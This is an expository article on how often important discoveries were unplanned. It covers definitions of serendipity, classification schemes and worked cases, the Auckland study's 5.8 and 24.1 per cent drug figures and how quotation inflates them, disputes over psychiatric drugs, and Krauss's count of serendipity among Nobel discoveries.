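# Estimates of how often important scientific and machine learning discoveries were unplanned

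## What counts as an unplanned discovery

People use estimates of the share of important scientific discoveries that nobody planned as evidence in arguments over research funding. A high share seems to favour letting scientists follow their curiosity, and a low one seems to favour directing research towards set goals.

Published estimates of the unplanned share, meaning the fraction of discoveries in a sample that count as unplanned, range from under a tenth to more than half. The difficulty is deciding which discoveries count. Penicillin, Viagra and heat-resistant rubber are all stock examples of lucky discovery, but they were lucky in different ways. Alexander Fleming found penicillin after a stray mould grew on one of his culture plates. Pfizer found Viagra while testing a heart drug, which involved no accident but produced a result the company hadn't been looking for. Charles Goodyear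 spent ten years looking for a way to make rubber keep its shape in heat and cold, and found it when some of his rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove.

### Where the word "serendipity" comes from

A find of this kind is usually called serendipity. The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word in a letter to Horace Mann on 28 January 1754, which The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) reprints. Walpole had read a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of". In his example, one of the princes worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had recently come down the road, because something had eaten the grass only on the left, where it was worse. *The Structure of Serendipity* (de Rond and Thietart, 2005) retells a fuller version in which the animal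 is a camel, and the princes describe it so accurately that its owner accuses them of stealing it.

The princes came across the tracks by accident, since they were not looking for a camel, and showed sagacity by drawing the right conclusion from some chewed grass. Most later writers keep both parts of the definition and use "serendipity" to mean a valuable finding that comes from chance and the skill to recognise it.

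Scholars disagree about how much of serendipity is skill and how much is chance. De Rond and Thietart treat it as an ability to connect observations that belong together, with chance supplying only the raw material. In the magazine Horizons, the historian Lorraine Daston similarly describes a researcher already primed to notice small hints, which makes serendipity an everyday event. In the same article, the philosopher Telmo Pievani grades cases by how much chance they involve and puts the detective work of the princes of Serendip at the least accidental end. Far more discoveries are serendipitous under Daston's reading than if only the most accidental cases on Pievani's scale count.

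The word "serendipity" reached the social sciences through the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who first used it in print in 1945 and defined it in 1948. He meant a researcher coming across an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum", an observation that nobody was looking for, that clashes with accepted theory, and that matters enough to start a new theory or extend an old one. Walpole had insisted that finding a thing you are looking for does not qualify. Merton called this too restrictive an account of what serendipity does in science, in private notes that Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, read in Merton's archive. Merton and Elinor Barber finished a book on the word in 1958, but according to Heinze (2005) it was not published until 2002, in Italian, and 2004, in English. De Rond and Thietart report that the word had appeared in print only 135 times by 1958, but about 13,000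 times in newspapers during the 1990s. Its meaning had also become vague, and one correspondent who sent Merton an example admitted to not knowing what was serendipitous about it.

### Four questions to ask of a discovery

Because the single word covers so much, it helps to split "unplanned" into four questions and answer each one separately.

A discovery's target was unplanned if the finding answers a question that the project did not set out to answer. For example, in 1943 an explosion exposed soldiers to mustard gas, and the military sent investigators to learn whether an enemy bomb had caused it. The investigators noticed that the soldiers' white blood cell counts were falling, which suggested a treatment for cancers that produce too many white cells.

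One criterion is whether an accidental event, meaning an error, a coincidence or a stray observation, set off the finding. Barry Marshall was trying to grow the bacteria he suspected of causing stomach disease, and his laboratory threw out any culture plate that showed no growth after 48 hours. Over an Easter weekend the plates stayed in the incubator for five days, and the bacteria grew. This discovery meets the criterion even though Marshall was deliberately looking for the bacteria.

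One test of whether a discovery was unplanned is whether the researchers, or their field, had predicted the result. By this test, it doesn't matter whether they planned the experiment. The chemists who discovered nuclear fission designed experiments to find out whether bombarding uranium produced radium, and got a result that nobody had foreseen.

A discovery can count as unplanned if the finding was planned but proved important for a purpose nobody had in mind. For example, doctors were already prescribing minoxidil for high blood pressure when they learned that it makes hair grow.

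A discovery can meet one of these criteria but not the other three. Much of the literature on definitions consists of proposals about which combination should count as an unplanned discovery.

### How scholars sort the cases

In a 1989 book of case histories, the chemist Royston Roberts drew the distinction that later authors use most. He used "true serendipity" for accidentally discovering something the researcher was not seeking, and "pseudoserendipity" for accidentally reaching a goal the researcher was seeking, as Goodyear did.

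The philosopher Samantha Copeland doubts that the distinction is fundamental. *On Serendipity in Science* (2017) points out that Goodyear wanted stable rubber, but that he wasn't using the stove that day to test a hypothesis about heating rubber with sulphur. His discovery was only indirectly related to what he was doing at the time, which Copeland considers the mark of serendipity in general. A count of unplanned discoveries would therefore include Goodyear's under Copeland's view but exclude it under a strict reading of Walpole's definition.

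Pek van Andel, a Dutch researcher who has collected more than 1,000 cases, defined serendipity as "the art of making an unsought finding". His *Anatomy of the Unsought Finding* (1994) presents its "serendipity patterns" as a list, not a classification, according to its abstract. He later sorted cases into three categories, described in the news agency AFP's *From America to Viagra* (2016). Pseudo-serendipity has Roberts's meaning. In positive serendipity the discoverer finds something unsought and confirms it by further study, while in negative serendipity the discoverer takes the finding no further, as when Columbus reached America and believed he was in Asia. The online encyclopedia 241 Things adds the contrasting case of a plain search that succeeds. Alexandre Yersin, convinced that plague was an infection, travelled to Asia to find its cause, bribed his way to a victim's body and saw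 the bacillus under his microscope. According to the same entry, the categories cannot always be separated in practice. Counts also tend to miss negative serendipity, because lists of discoveries credit whoever interpreted the finding correctly.

De Rond and Thietart combine Roberts's distinction with a second one, between pure accident and a by-product of how researchers designed the work. They class penicillin as true serendipity through pure accident, sildenafil (the chemical name of Viagra) as true serendipity through design, and the structure of DNA as pseudoserendipity through accident. James Watson and Francis Crick knew what they were looking for, but they happened to share an office with a crystallographer, Jerry Donohue, who told them that the textbook forms of two DNA components were wrong. The fourth case, a method for copying DNA known as PCR, fits the scheme poorly. Kary Mullis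 was looking for a better way to work with DNA and combined existing techniques in his head while driving at night. De Rond and Thietart allow that eccentricity may have mattered more than chance. It is hard to name any inventive work that a definition broad enough to include PCR would exclude.

The most careful scheme is Yaqub's. He started from 118 examples in Merton's archive and sorted them by two criteria: whether the researchers were pursuing a defined problem, and what kind of problem the discovery solved. This gives four types:

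- Walpolian: a targeted search solves a different problem, as with the mustard gas investigators.
- Mertonian: a targeted search solves its own problem by an unexpected route, as with Goodyear.
- Bushian, after the American science administrator Vannevar Bush: a search with no particular problem in mind solves a problem that already exists. Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which turned out to be saccharin.
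- Stephanian, after the economist Paula Stephan: a search with no particular problem in mind yields an answer to a question that nobody has yet asked. Hans Christian Oersted saw an electric current move a compass needle in 1820, and the telegraph came later.

Yaqub also describes four mechanisms by which discoveries come about, which are separate from his types. In theory-led serendipity, existing theory makes an odd result stand out. In observer-led serendipity, a particular person's habits or instruments matter. For example, about 500 people watched a demonstration of glowing gases in 1912, but only Georges Claude saw a commercial lamp in it. Error-borne serendipity starts from a spill, a contamination or a forgotten dish. In network-emergent serendipity, the finding needs several people, as when Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could make sense of the background noise in their antenna only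 after they contacted other physicists. One discovery can involve several mechanisms. Yaqub found no sign that particular mechanisms go with particular types (chi-squared 10.82, p = 0.28), but he had not verified the histories behind his examples and considers the test cursory.

Two of the four types, Walpolian and Mertonian, arise inside targeted research. This weakens the usual argument that a high share of unplanned discoveries means research should be less directed. If most unplanned discoveries were of these two types, they would be coming from projects with set goals, and the high share would be a reason to give those projects some latitude in their methods and in what they follow up. Yaqub concludes that the distribution across types may matter more than the total.

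The boundaries between the types are not sharp, as he admits. Fahlberg's sugar research looks untargeted to anyone who doesn't know that a sugar import company was paying for it. The classification also depends on how much of the history a coder considers. A coder who looks only at the moment when Goodyear's mixture hit the stove might call the discovery Bushian, while one who includes the preceding ten years will call it Mertonian.

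### A label that fits only afterwards

Copeland argues that nobody can call an observation serendipitous when they make it, because the label requires a valuable outcome, which comes later. Her best evidence is a case that Bernard Barber and Renée Fox described in 1958. Two scientists, Dr Kellner and Dr Thomas, separately noticed that the ears of their laboratory rabbits had gone floppy. Both were surprised and curious. The accident and the insight were much the same in both laboratories, but only Thomas pursued the observation far enough to discover what the enzyme papain does to ear cartilage.

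The share of discoveries that were unplanned counts only successes. *Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) calls this a kind of publication bias, since people tell such stories only when they end well. If half of all major discoveries were unplanned, it would not follow that an unplanned observation has a 50% chance of leading to a discovery, or a better chance than a planned experiment. Estimating those chances would also require cases like Kellner's, in which an unplanned observation led to no discovery, and hardly anyone records them.

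Researchers also decide in hindsight where one discovery ends and the next begins. John Cade unexpectedly found that lithium made guinea pigs lethargic, then ran a clinical trial in which it calmed patients with mania, as he expected. Alan Baumeister and colleagues treat these as two discoveries, one serendipitous and one planned. Copeland objects that the guinea pig observation didn't count as a discovery until the trial succeeded, so there was only one process. In a sample, Cade's work would count as one unplanned discovery out of two on Baumeister's view, and one out of one on Copeland's.

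### Four cases under four definitions

A study that counts unplanned discoveries has to decide in advance what qualifies. It draws its cases from a list of discoveries called the sampling frame. People called coders then decide whether each case counts as unplanned, following a set of written rules called the codebook. Coder agreement is how often independent coders classify the same case alike, corrected for matches expected from guessing alone.

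The table below applies the four questions to four famous cases. An observation counts as stray only if it fell outside what the experimenters meant to record.

| Discovery | Unplanned target? | Accidental event? | Unexpected result? | Unforeseen use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin, 1928 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No |
| X-rays, 1895 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pulsars, 1967 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
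| Sildenafil, 1990s | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unplanned share | 3 or 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Penicillin is the most famous of the four cases and the least settled. Fleming wrote in 1929 that a mould had contaminated a plate of staphylococcus bacteria and that the colonies around it were dissolving. Blake (2025) explains in *The Penicillin Myth* that this cannot be quite right, because penicillin kills bacteria only while they are growing and leaves full-grown colonies alone. In 1970 the bacteriologist Ronald Hare proposed an explanation that involves even more luck than the legend: mould and bacteria had reached the plate at about the same time, Fleming had not put it in the incubator, and a cold spell at the end of July 1928 had let the mould grow ahead of the bacteria. Hare reproduced the effect at low temperatures and found the cold spell in the weather records.

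In a rival account from 1989, Robert Root-Bernstein suggests that Fleming was testing the mould as another possible source of lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down bacteria, and was surprised when it stopped bacteria that lysozyme does not harm. Fleming had discovered lysozyme earlier, and for years he looked for it in whatever he could get, including tears from animals at London Zoo. His first notebook entry on the mould, dated 30 October 1928, describes a planned experiment.

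Blake prefers this second account, which explains the notebook better but requires Fleming and his colleagues to have misremembered which plate they saw. Both accounts begin with a stray mould, so the discovery involved an accident either way. Whether Fleming found what he was looking for is less clear, because someone who looks for one antibacterial substance and finds another has met a broadly described goal but not a narrowly described one. Published classifications differ on this point. De Rond and Thietart call penicillin true serendipity, while AFP's summary of van Andel's scheme gives it as the example of pseudo-serendipity.

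X-rays are easier to classify. Wilhelm Röntgen was passing electricity through a tube of thin gas, which he had wrapped in black card, when a fluorescent screen nearby lit up. Historians do not know exactly what he was investigating, but nothing suggests that he was looking for a new kind of radiation, and he described the finding as an accident. Krauss (2026), in *Predictable Serendipity*, attributes the discovery to the new instrument and holds that others with the same kind of tube could have made it. That may well be true, and it is compatible with every yes the table gives X-rays. Medicine soon adopted X-rays, and Röntgen had not planned that either, but the last column has a no because the fourth question covers only planned findings. Without that restriction, the share of yes answers in that column would rise from one in four to two in four.

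Jocelyn Bell discovered pulsars, stars that send out regular radio pulses, when she noticed an odd trace in the output of a radio telescope that her group at Cambridge had built to study other objects. She saw the trace several times before she followed it up. Ross and colleagues call the observation accidental. Under the rule above it was not, because the telescope was meant to record radio signals from the sky. The pulsar's entry in the result column is also debatable. Yaqub notes that the astronomers Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky had predicted such objects three decades earlier, and that the discovery counts as serendipitous only because the observers did not know of the prediction. He contrasts it with the Higgs boson, which also took decades to confirm but which physicists were looking for when they found it. If a prediction by anyone in the field makes a result expected, the pulsar's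 entry changes to no and the share in that column falls to three in four.

Sildenafil came out of a Pfizer programme on angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. The drug did little for angina, but men in the trials reported erections, and Pfizer ran new trials on impotence. Safety trials record side effects and generally use healthy young men, so the observation was a by-product of the trial design. Pfizer lost its British patent in 2000 because the invention was ruled obvious, which de Rond and Thietart connect with a growing awareness among some Pfizer scientists that the drug would probably work. But the ruling concerned what an expert could have inferred by the date of the patent, so it is weak evidence of what staff expected during the first trials. A larger question is what counts as the discovery. If it was the effect on erections, the target was unplanned, but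 if it was the molecule, Pfizer's chemists made it deliberately as a heart drug and only its later use was unforeseen.

The same four histories therefore give an unplanned share of 25, 50 or 100 per cent, depending on the column. Walpole's rule, which requires both an accident and an unplanned target, gives one in four or two in four, depending on which account of penicillin the coder believes. If the codebook uses Ross and colleagues' looser sense of accident for Bell's trace, then to be consistent, it should also use it for the side effects of sildenafil, which raises the second column from two in four to four in four.

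These figures do not describe science as a whole, because the sampling frame contains only cases famous for luck. Adding two discoveries that came from deliberate searches, Yersin's plague bacillus and the Higgs boson, brings the frame to six cases. Under the same coding rules, the share with an unexpected result falls from 100 to 67 per cent, and the share with an accidental event from 50 to 33 per cent.

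## Counts from the histories of drugs

Drugs are a good place to start counting because regulators keep lists of the ones they approve. These lists were not compiled with accidental discoveries in mind, so a researcher can start from one and count the drugs with an accident in their history. Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012), at the University of Auckland, tried this in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*. Other writers still quote their finding that 24 per cent of the drugs on the market trace back to serendipity. The paper also gives a figure of 5.8 per cent, based on the same 84 drugs.

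### From 84 drugs to 24 per cent

Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues searched four sources for drugs whose stories included an accident, rather than checking each approved drug. Three were books: *Laughing Gas, Viagra, and Lipitor* by Li, *Happy Accidents* by Meyers, and *Drug Discovery, a History* by Sneader. The fourth was a 1999 paper by Kubinyi that listed serendipitous drugs. A story qualified only if it had both a chance event and someone who saw what the event meant.

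They then sorted the stories by where the accident happened. Cisplatin is in the laboratory group. In the 1960s Barnett Rosenberg was studying how electric fields affect bacteria when platinum from his electrodes stopped the cells dividing, and a platinum compound became a cancer drug. Dimenhydrinate (Dramamine) is in the clinical group. Its makers developed it as an antihistamine, and a trial participant noticed that it helped with travel sickness.

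Next they looked up each drug in DrugBank, a public database, and kept it only if it was an approved small molecule in current use. (Small molecules are ordinary chemical compounds, as opposed to proteins such as antibodies.) This left 84 drugs, 31 from the laboratory and 53 from the clinic. These were 5.8 per cent of the 1,437 approved small molecules in DrugBank.

Finally, they searched DrugBank for derivatives of each parent drug, meaning drugs with a similar structure that treated the same condition. They measured similarity partly by the Tanimoto score, which is the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. They do not state how high the score had to be. The search found 263 derivatives, which raised the total to 347 drugs, or 24.1 per cent. Among cancer drugs, 13 parents and 18 derivatives made up 31 of 88, or 35.2 per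 cent.

### What moves the result

Counting derivatives quadruples the share, and whether to count them depends on the question. Chemists deliberately made carboplatin, a derivative of cisplatin, to get the same effect with less harm to the patient, and it did roughly what they expected. Because they would have had little cause to make it without cisplatin, an estimate of how much of medicine depends on past accidents has reason to include it. An estimate of how often discoveries are unplanned does not, because carboplatin itself involved no accident.

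Neither figure is strictly an unplanned share, because the numerator and denominator count different things. For the 5.8 per cent, the numerator counts original discoveries, while the denominator counts all drugs, including the 263 derivatives, so the calculation treats each derivative as a separate planned discovery. A consistent count would use families of drugs in both, but nobody has grouped the other 1,090 drugs into families. If each of them were its own family, the share would be 84 of 1,174, or 7.2 per cent. If their families were as large as the accidental ones, about four drugs each, the share would be 24.1 per cent again.

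Eight parent drugs also account for 116 of the 263 derivatives: penicillin, chlordiazepoxide (the first benzodiazepine tranquilliser), promethazine, sulfanilamide, chlorothiazide, norethindrone, amphetamine and imipramine. Recoding one of these parents can therefore move the total by more than a percentage point.

A search for similar structures doesn't show whether one drug was derived from another. The listed derivatives of norethindrone, a contraceptive hormone from the early 1950s, include progesterone, which the body makes and which chemists had isolated in the 1930s. Those of promethazine, an antihistamine, include chlorpromazine and several other antipsychotics, although derivatives were supposed to treat the same condition as the parent drug. The blood thinner dicoumarol appears twice, as a parent and, with a slightly different spelling, as a derivative of warfarin. LSD is listed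 as a parent, although it is not an approved medicine.

The choice of denominator matters less. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues cite a 2006 count by Overington and others of 1,204 small-molecule drugs. With that total, 5.8 per cent rises to 7.0 per cent and 24.1 per cent rises to 28.8 per cent. Both new figures are slightly too high if some of the 347 drugs are missing from the shorter list.

A more serious problem is that the method counts any drug without a recorded accident as planned, even if the drug's history is unknown. Popular histories do not cover most approved drugs. If the four sources covered the origins of only half the 1,437 drugs, the share among drugs with a known history would be 11.7 per cent instead of 5.8. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues also note that researchers may leave accidents out of their reports, and conclude that the true impact of serendipity is probably larger.

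The choice of sources biases the count in the other direction. Meyers's book and Kubinyi's paper are about chance discovery, so Meyers and Kubinyi had a reason to play up the accidents. But Sneader's general history has the largest effect on the count. The paper gives the sources for each drug, and 28 of the 84 appear only in Sneader, against four only in Meyers, three only in Li and none only in Kubinyi. Without Sneader's 28, the count would be 56 drugs, or 3.9 per cent. Only nine drugs appear in all four sources. With so little overlap, the four sources probably missed some stories, and a fifth would have raised the count again.

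The count also depends on the definition of serendipity. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues write that all the clinical cases, and many of the laboratory ones, are "pseudoserendipitous", Roberts's term for reaching a sought goal by accident. This looks like a mistake, because they define the clinical group as drugs that turned out to help with conditions other than those they were developed for, which Roberts called true serendipity. If the remark is taken as written, however, a count of true serendipity alone excludes all 53 clinical drugs. That leaves at most 31 drugs, or 2.2 per cent, and 10.2 per cent with their derivatives.

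| Rule for counting | Drugs counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent drugs from the laboratory only | 31 | 1,437 | 2.2% |
| Parent drugs, without those found only in Sneader | 56 | 1,437 | 3.9% |
| All parent drugs | 84 | 1,437 | 5.8% |
| All parent drugs, 2006 total | 84 | 1,204 | 7.0% |
| Parent drugs, derivatives removed from both sides | 84 | 1,174 | 7.2% |
| Laboratory parents and their derivatives | 147 | 1,437 | 10.2% |
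| All parents and derivatives | 347 | 1,437 | 24.1% |
| All parents and derivatives, 2006 total | 347 | 1,204 | 28.8% |

### Planned drugs on the list

Some of the 84 are surprising, such as captopril, a standard textbook example of a designed drug, which lowers blood pressure by blocking an enzyme. In the 1970s Miguel Ondetti and David Cushman at the company Squibb inferred the shape of the enzyme's active site from a similar enzyme whose structure was known, and built a molecule to fit it. The project did draw on an earlier lucky finding, that the venom of a Brazilian viper contains substances that block the same enzyme. But very few drugs would count as planned if one lucky observation anywhere in their background were enough to rule them out.

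Imatinib came from a project at Ciba-Geigy, now part of Novartis, to block the abnormal enzyme that drives one type of leukaemia. The chemists started from a compound found in a search for blockers of a different enzyme, and altered it to block the leukaemia enzyme. Doctors later gave imatinib to patients with a rare tumour of the digestive tract because they knew it also blocked the protein that drives most of those tumours. Imatinib is counted in the clinical group, although neither use began with a chance observation in a clinic.

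Sorafenib is harder to classify as planned or unplanned. Bayer and Onyx tested about 200,000 compounds against an enzyme called RAF and improved the best of them. The resulting drug also blocks receptors that tumours need to grow blood vessels, which probably explains much of its effect on kidney cancer. The companies planned the target and the method, but they did not expect this second effect.

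Removing all three drugs and captopril's eight derivatives lowers the shares only slightly, from 5.8 to 5.6 per cent and from 24.1 to 23.4 per cent. Some recoding also changes the cancer figure little. The 13 parent drugs counted under cancer include aspirin and celecoxib, which are mainly painkillers, while the chemotherapy drugs procarbazine and mercaptopurine appear under other headings. Replacing the two painkillers with the two chemotherapy drugs, and adding mercaptopurine's derivative thioguanine, gives 32 of 88, compared with the paper's 31. Excluding derivatives lowers the cancer share to 13 of 88, or 14.8 per cent.

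### The dispute over psychiatric drugs

Drugs that act on the brain and nerves are the largest group among the 84. The journalist Alex Philippidis, who reported the study for a trade magazine in 2012, counted 22 of them, or 26.2 per cent, ahead of 15 cardiovascular drugs and 13 cancer drugs. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of designing drugs that cross from the blood into the brain and to the shortage of laboratory tests for mental illness. That may be right, but they give the total number of cancer drugs and not of brain drugs, so a reader cannot tell whether brain drugs come from accidents more often or are simply more numerous.

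Jeste, Gillin and Wyatt claimed in 1979 that few if any of the important discoveries in psychiatry were truly serendipitous. In 2008 the psychiatrist Donald Klein took the opposite view, that chance had produced all the large families of psychiatric drugs. He complained in *'Serendipity' Endangered in Psychiatric Research* (PsychiatryOnline) that people who quote Pasteur on chance and the prepared mind put too much weight on the preparation. Philippidis cites a 2006 review in which Thomas Ban also counts chlorpromazine, the first modern antipsychotic, as serendipitous.

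Even people who took part in the same discovery can disagree about whether it happened by chance. *The role of serendipity in the discovery of the clinical effects* (López-Muñoz, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) compares the accounts of two members of the team that introduced chlorpromazine. Pierre Deniker credited the synthesis of new compounds and the hypothesis that medicine could treat mental disorders, while Jean Thuillier said the discovery happened by chance.

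Chlorpromazine's history supports both of them. According to *Antipsychotic drugs at 75*, chemists at Rhône-Poulenc began making compounds of its type in the 1940s in a failed search for a malaria drug. Some turned out to be good antihistamines. The navy surgeon Henri Laborit put one of these, promethazine, into a mixture of drugs against surgical shock. In 1952 he and two colleagues reported that a newer compound, chlorpromazine, made patients lose interest in their surroundings, and suggested that it might be useful in psychiatry. Chemists made the compounds deliberately at every stage, but not for the purpose that made chlorpromazine famous. The Auckland count includes chlorpromazine among the derivatives of promethazine, although Philippidis says that the count omits it. One of the best-known accidents in psychiatry is therefore counted only as a by-product of another drug.

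In *Toward standardized usage of the word serendipity in the historiography of psychopharmacology*, Baumeister, Hawkins and López-Muñoz tried to settle the argument by applying a fixed definition to 18 discoveries. They counted a finding as serendipitous if the researcher did not expect it or was not looking for it, even if the work that led to it was systematic. The most common pattern was a serendipitous observation followed by a deliberate demonstration that the drug worked in patients. The 2012 paper expands this into four patterns, with an example of each.

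The anti-epileptic effect of valproic acid was discovered purely by chance. In 1963 Georges Carraz was testing a series of compounds against seizures and used valproic acid to dissolve them. Every solution worked, and Carraz realised that the solvent was responsible.

The discovery of imipramine as an antidepressant combined chance and planning. The psychiatrist Roland Kuhn asked the firm Geigy for a new antipsychotic, but the drug it sent did little for psychosis and made some patients agitated. However, three patients with depressive psychosis improved markedly within a few weeks, so Kuhn deliberately gave the drug to 37 more depressed patients.

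A drug developed deliberately can also turn out to have an unplanned use. Fischer and von Mering developed the barbiturates as sleeping drugs. In 1912 Alfred Hauptmann, a young doctor kept awake by his epileptic patients' seizures, gave them the barbiturate phenobarbital to sedate them at night. Their seizures became rarer and weaker, even during the day.

Haloperidol is the example of a fully planned discovery. Paul Janssen knew that heavy amphetamine use, then common among professional cyclists, could cause something like paranoid schizophrenia. He reasoned that a drug that counteracts amphetamine might treat psychosis, tested a series of compounds his company had already made, and developed the strongest. Other histories start earlier, with Janssen trying to make better painkillers and noticing that one compound made mice behave as if they had received chlorpromazine. Someone classifying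 the discovery from those histories would not call it fully planned.

Ten of the Auckland parent drugs also appear in this classification, which allows a small comparison of the two methods. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues count all ten as serendipitous. López-Muñoz and colleagues code valproic acid and LSD as purely serendipitous; imipramine, lithium, meprobamate and the class that includes iproniazid as serendipitous observations with planned follow-up; and phenobarbital as planned first and serendipitous later. They find no serendipity in chlordiazepoxide, reserpine or haloperidol. By their coding, seven of the ten drugs count as serendipitous if a serendipitous step at either stage is enough, and two if the whole discovery has to qualify. Removing the three drugs in which they find no serendipity, along with their 23 derivatives, would reduce the Auckland total to 321, or 22.3 per cent.

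This also explains much of the disagreement between Jeste's side and Klein's. Both can accept the facts about imipramine and still disagree on whether Kuhn's three patients were the discovery or only the prompt for it, as Baumeister and Copeland do over lithium. The later trial doesn't affect whether the project found what it was looking for, because Geigy and Kuhn wanted an antipsychotic and got an antidepressant. By that test, "few if any" is too strong a claim about the drugs of the 1950s, and so is "all", given reserpine and haloperidol.

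### Newer antidepressants

The most recent count uses the same four patterns but has a very different result. In *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, López-Muñoz, D’Ocón and colleagues (2025) classified 20 antidepressants from fluoxetine (Prozac) onwards. They coded 18 as fully planned, two as mixed and none as purely serendipitous. One of the mixed cases is moclobemide, which chemists at a laboratory in Basel made in 1972 to lower blood fats. It failed at that, but in rats it blocked an enzyme that older antidepressants also block. The other is esketamine, a form of the anaesthetic ketamine. According to the paper, its effect on depression was first noticed among people who took ketamine recreationally.

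The unplanned share here is therefore at most 10 per cent, in a field where Klein thought chance had once produced everything. López-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that drug discovery has changed since the 1980s. Companies now design drugs around known targets, doctors have less time to watch their patients, and controlled trials make chance observations less likely.

Some of the difference, however, comes from the sources. The researchers in this study relied on original papers, company documents and interviews, and they acknowledge that these show only what the discoverers chose to report. The 2012 paper had already warned that scientists tend to attribute their discoveries afterwards to a well-planned hypothesis. Company papers therefore probably understate the role of luck, which collections of accident stories exaggerate.

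The count can also miss unexpected uses. The paper mentions atomoxetine, which its makers developed as an antidepressant but which worked better for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. US regulators approved it for that purpose in 2002. It would count as serendipitous under the Auckland rule for clinical cases, but it is missing from the table of 20 because it never became an antidepressant.

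The 18 planned drugs are not independent of earlier accidents either. Work on imipramine and iproniazid led to the theory that depression involves a shortage of certain brain chemicals, and most of the newer drugs are based on that theory. The team that developed fluoxetine started from the observation that antihistamines such as diphenhydramine block the uptake of these chemicals. Diphenhydramine is one of the 84 Auckland drugs, but fluoxetine does not count as its derivative because it treats a different condition. So even the broader Auckland total, which is meant to include the consequences of accidents, leaves out those that came about through a theory.

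### Drugs that moved from one disease to another

Another approach starts from the most important drugs, regardless of how they were developed. In *The most transformative drugs of the past 25 years*, Kesselheim and Avorn (2013) surveyed about 180 expert physicians at 30 leading US medical centres to identify the new drugs in their specialties that had transformed care. *The roles of academia, rare diseases, and repurposing* (2015) traces the development of 26 such drugs or drug classes, nearly all of them approved between 1984 and 2009. Nine of the 26 (35 per cent) were repurposed from products for a different condition. Ten (38 per cent) began as treatments for rare diseases and later proved to have much broader uses.

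These cases are a better sample than the Auckland stories in one respect, because physicians chose them for their importance and not for their origins. But there are only 26 of them, and even in a random sample of that size, 35 per cent would be compatible with a true figure of about 19 to 54 per cent. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the nine and the ten overlap, so the number of drugs with uses beyond their first purpose could be anything from 10 to 19.

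Repurposing is also a poor measure of accident, because a company can test an old drug on a new disease on purpose. Sildenafil moved to a new condition because of an unexpected side effect, but Philippidis describes a US government programme from 2012 that looked for new uses systematically. Eight companies offered 58 shelved compounds, and academic researchers sent in about 160 preliminary applications to try them on other diseases. Any success from that programme would count as a repurposed drug, even though it was planned from the start. Similarly, a company may choose a rare disease as the first use of a drug that it already expects to sell more widely. The 35 per cent is best read as an upper limit on the share of these 26 drugs that reached their eventual use through an accidental change of disease.

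Two larger studies of drug origins can be misread in a similar way. Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and found that only 9.4 per cent of small-molecule drugs came from target-based tests, in which researchers pick a molecule in the body that they think matters in a disease and look for compounds that act on it. Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann, in *The discovery of first‑in‑class drugs*, attributed 78 of 113 drugs, or 69 per cent, to target-based approaches. Their sample was much narrower, covering only first-of-their-kind drugs that US regulators approved from 1999 to 2013, and it included proteins as well as small molecules.

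Drugs that do not start from a target can still be planned, so the remaining 90.6 or 31 per cent is not a measure of luck. A laboratory may test thousands of compounds on diseased cells to see which ones help, without any theory of why, and find what it was looking for. Or it may start from a compound whose effects doctors already know and try to improve it, which is how most of the drugs in Eder and colleagues' sample that did not start from a target came about.

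### How the 24 per cent changes in quotation

The figure began to change within the original paper. According to its abstract, the discovery of 5.8 per cent of drugs "involved serendipity", and 24.1 per cent of drugs can be traced to serendipitous events if derivatives are included. According to its conclusion, 35.2 per cent of cancer drugs "were discovered by serendipity", although more than half of those are derivatives that chemists went looking for.

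Later writers usually cite the larger figure without mentioning that it includes derivatives. The 2025 antidepressant paper reports that serendipity positively influenced 24 per cent of all drugs during their development. This is close to the original conclusion, but the paper does not mention that three-quarters of these drugs qualify through a related drug. UBC's *Smarter than AI*, a commentary from a company that sells services to drug makers, calls serendipitous discovery "responsible for 25% of marketed drugs" and says that one in four drugs owes its origin to it. Philippidis, writing in the year the study appeared, was more careful, giving the 5.8 per cent figure first and explaining that the researchers reached 24.1 per cent by widening their definition.

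## Counts from lists of major discoveries in physics, astronomy and other sciences

The Auckland researchers started from stories about accidents and then identified the drugs involved. Other researchers first fixed a list of major discoveries and then coded each one as planned or unplanned. Discoveries get onto these lists for their importance, whether or not they have a colourful history. The share found to be unplanned ranges from about 17 per cent for science as a whole to 90 per cent for the ten best-known discoveries of one telescope.

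### Lists that cover all the sciences

The largest count is by Alexander Krauss of the Spanish National Research Council and the London School of Economics. In *Predictable serendipity*, Krauss examined more than 750 major discoveries and found a reported serendipitous moment in about one in six, or roughly 125. The list includes all 533 Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in science from 1901 to 2022. According to *Serendipity Revisited*, a commentary on the study, the more than 200 others come from science textbooks and "top 100" lists of great scientists. They include discoveries from the centuries before the prize existed.

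The breadth of the list probably lowers the share. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) counts an experimental finding, a theory or a method as a major discovery if it opened new paths of inquiry and had a lasting impact. Of the 533 Nobel discoveries, 149 are methods, such as the electron microscope. Krauss traced the history of the ten most used tools and found that their inventors generally set out to overcome a known limit of an older tool, which leaves less room for accident. If none of the 149 methods had a serendipitous moment, removing them would raise the share from 17 to about 21 per cent.

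Because the count relies on reports, a discovery counts as planned if nobody recorded an accident, as with the drugs, although the careers of Nobel laureates are much better documented than the origins of most medicines. On the other hand, an otherwise planned project counts as serendipitous if it had a single serendipitous moment.

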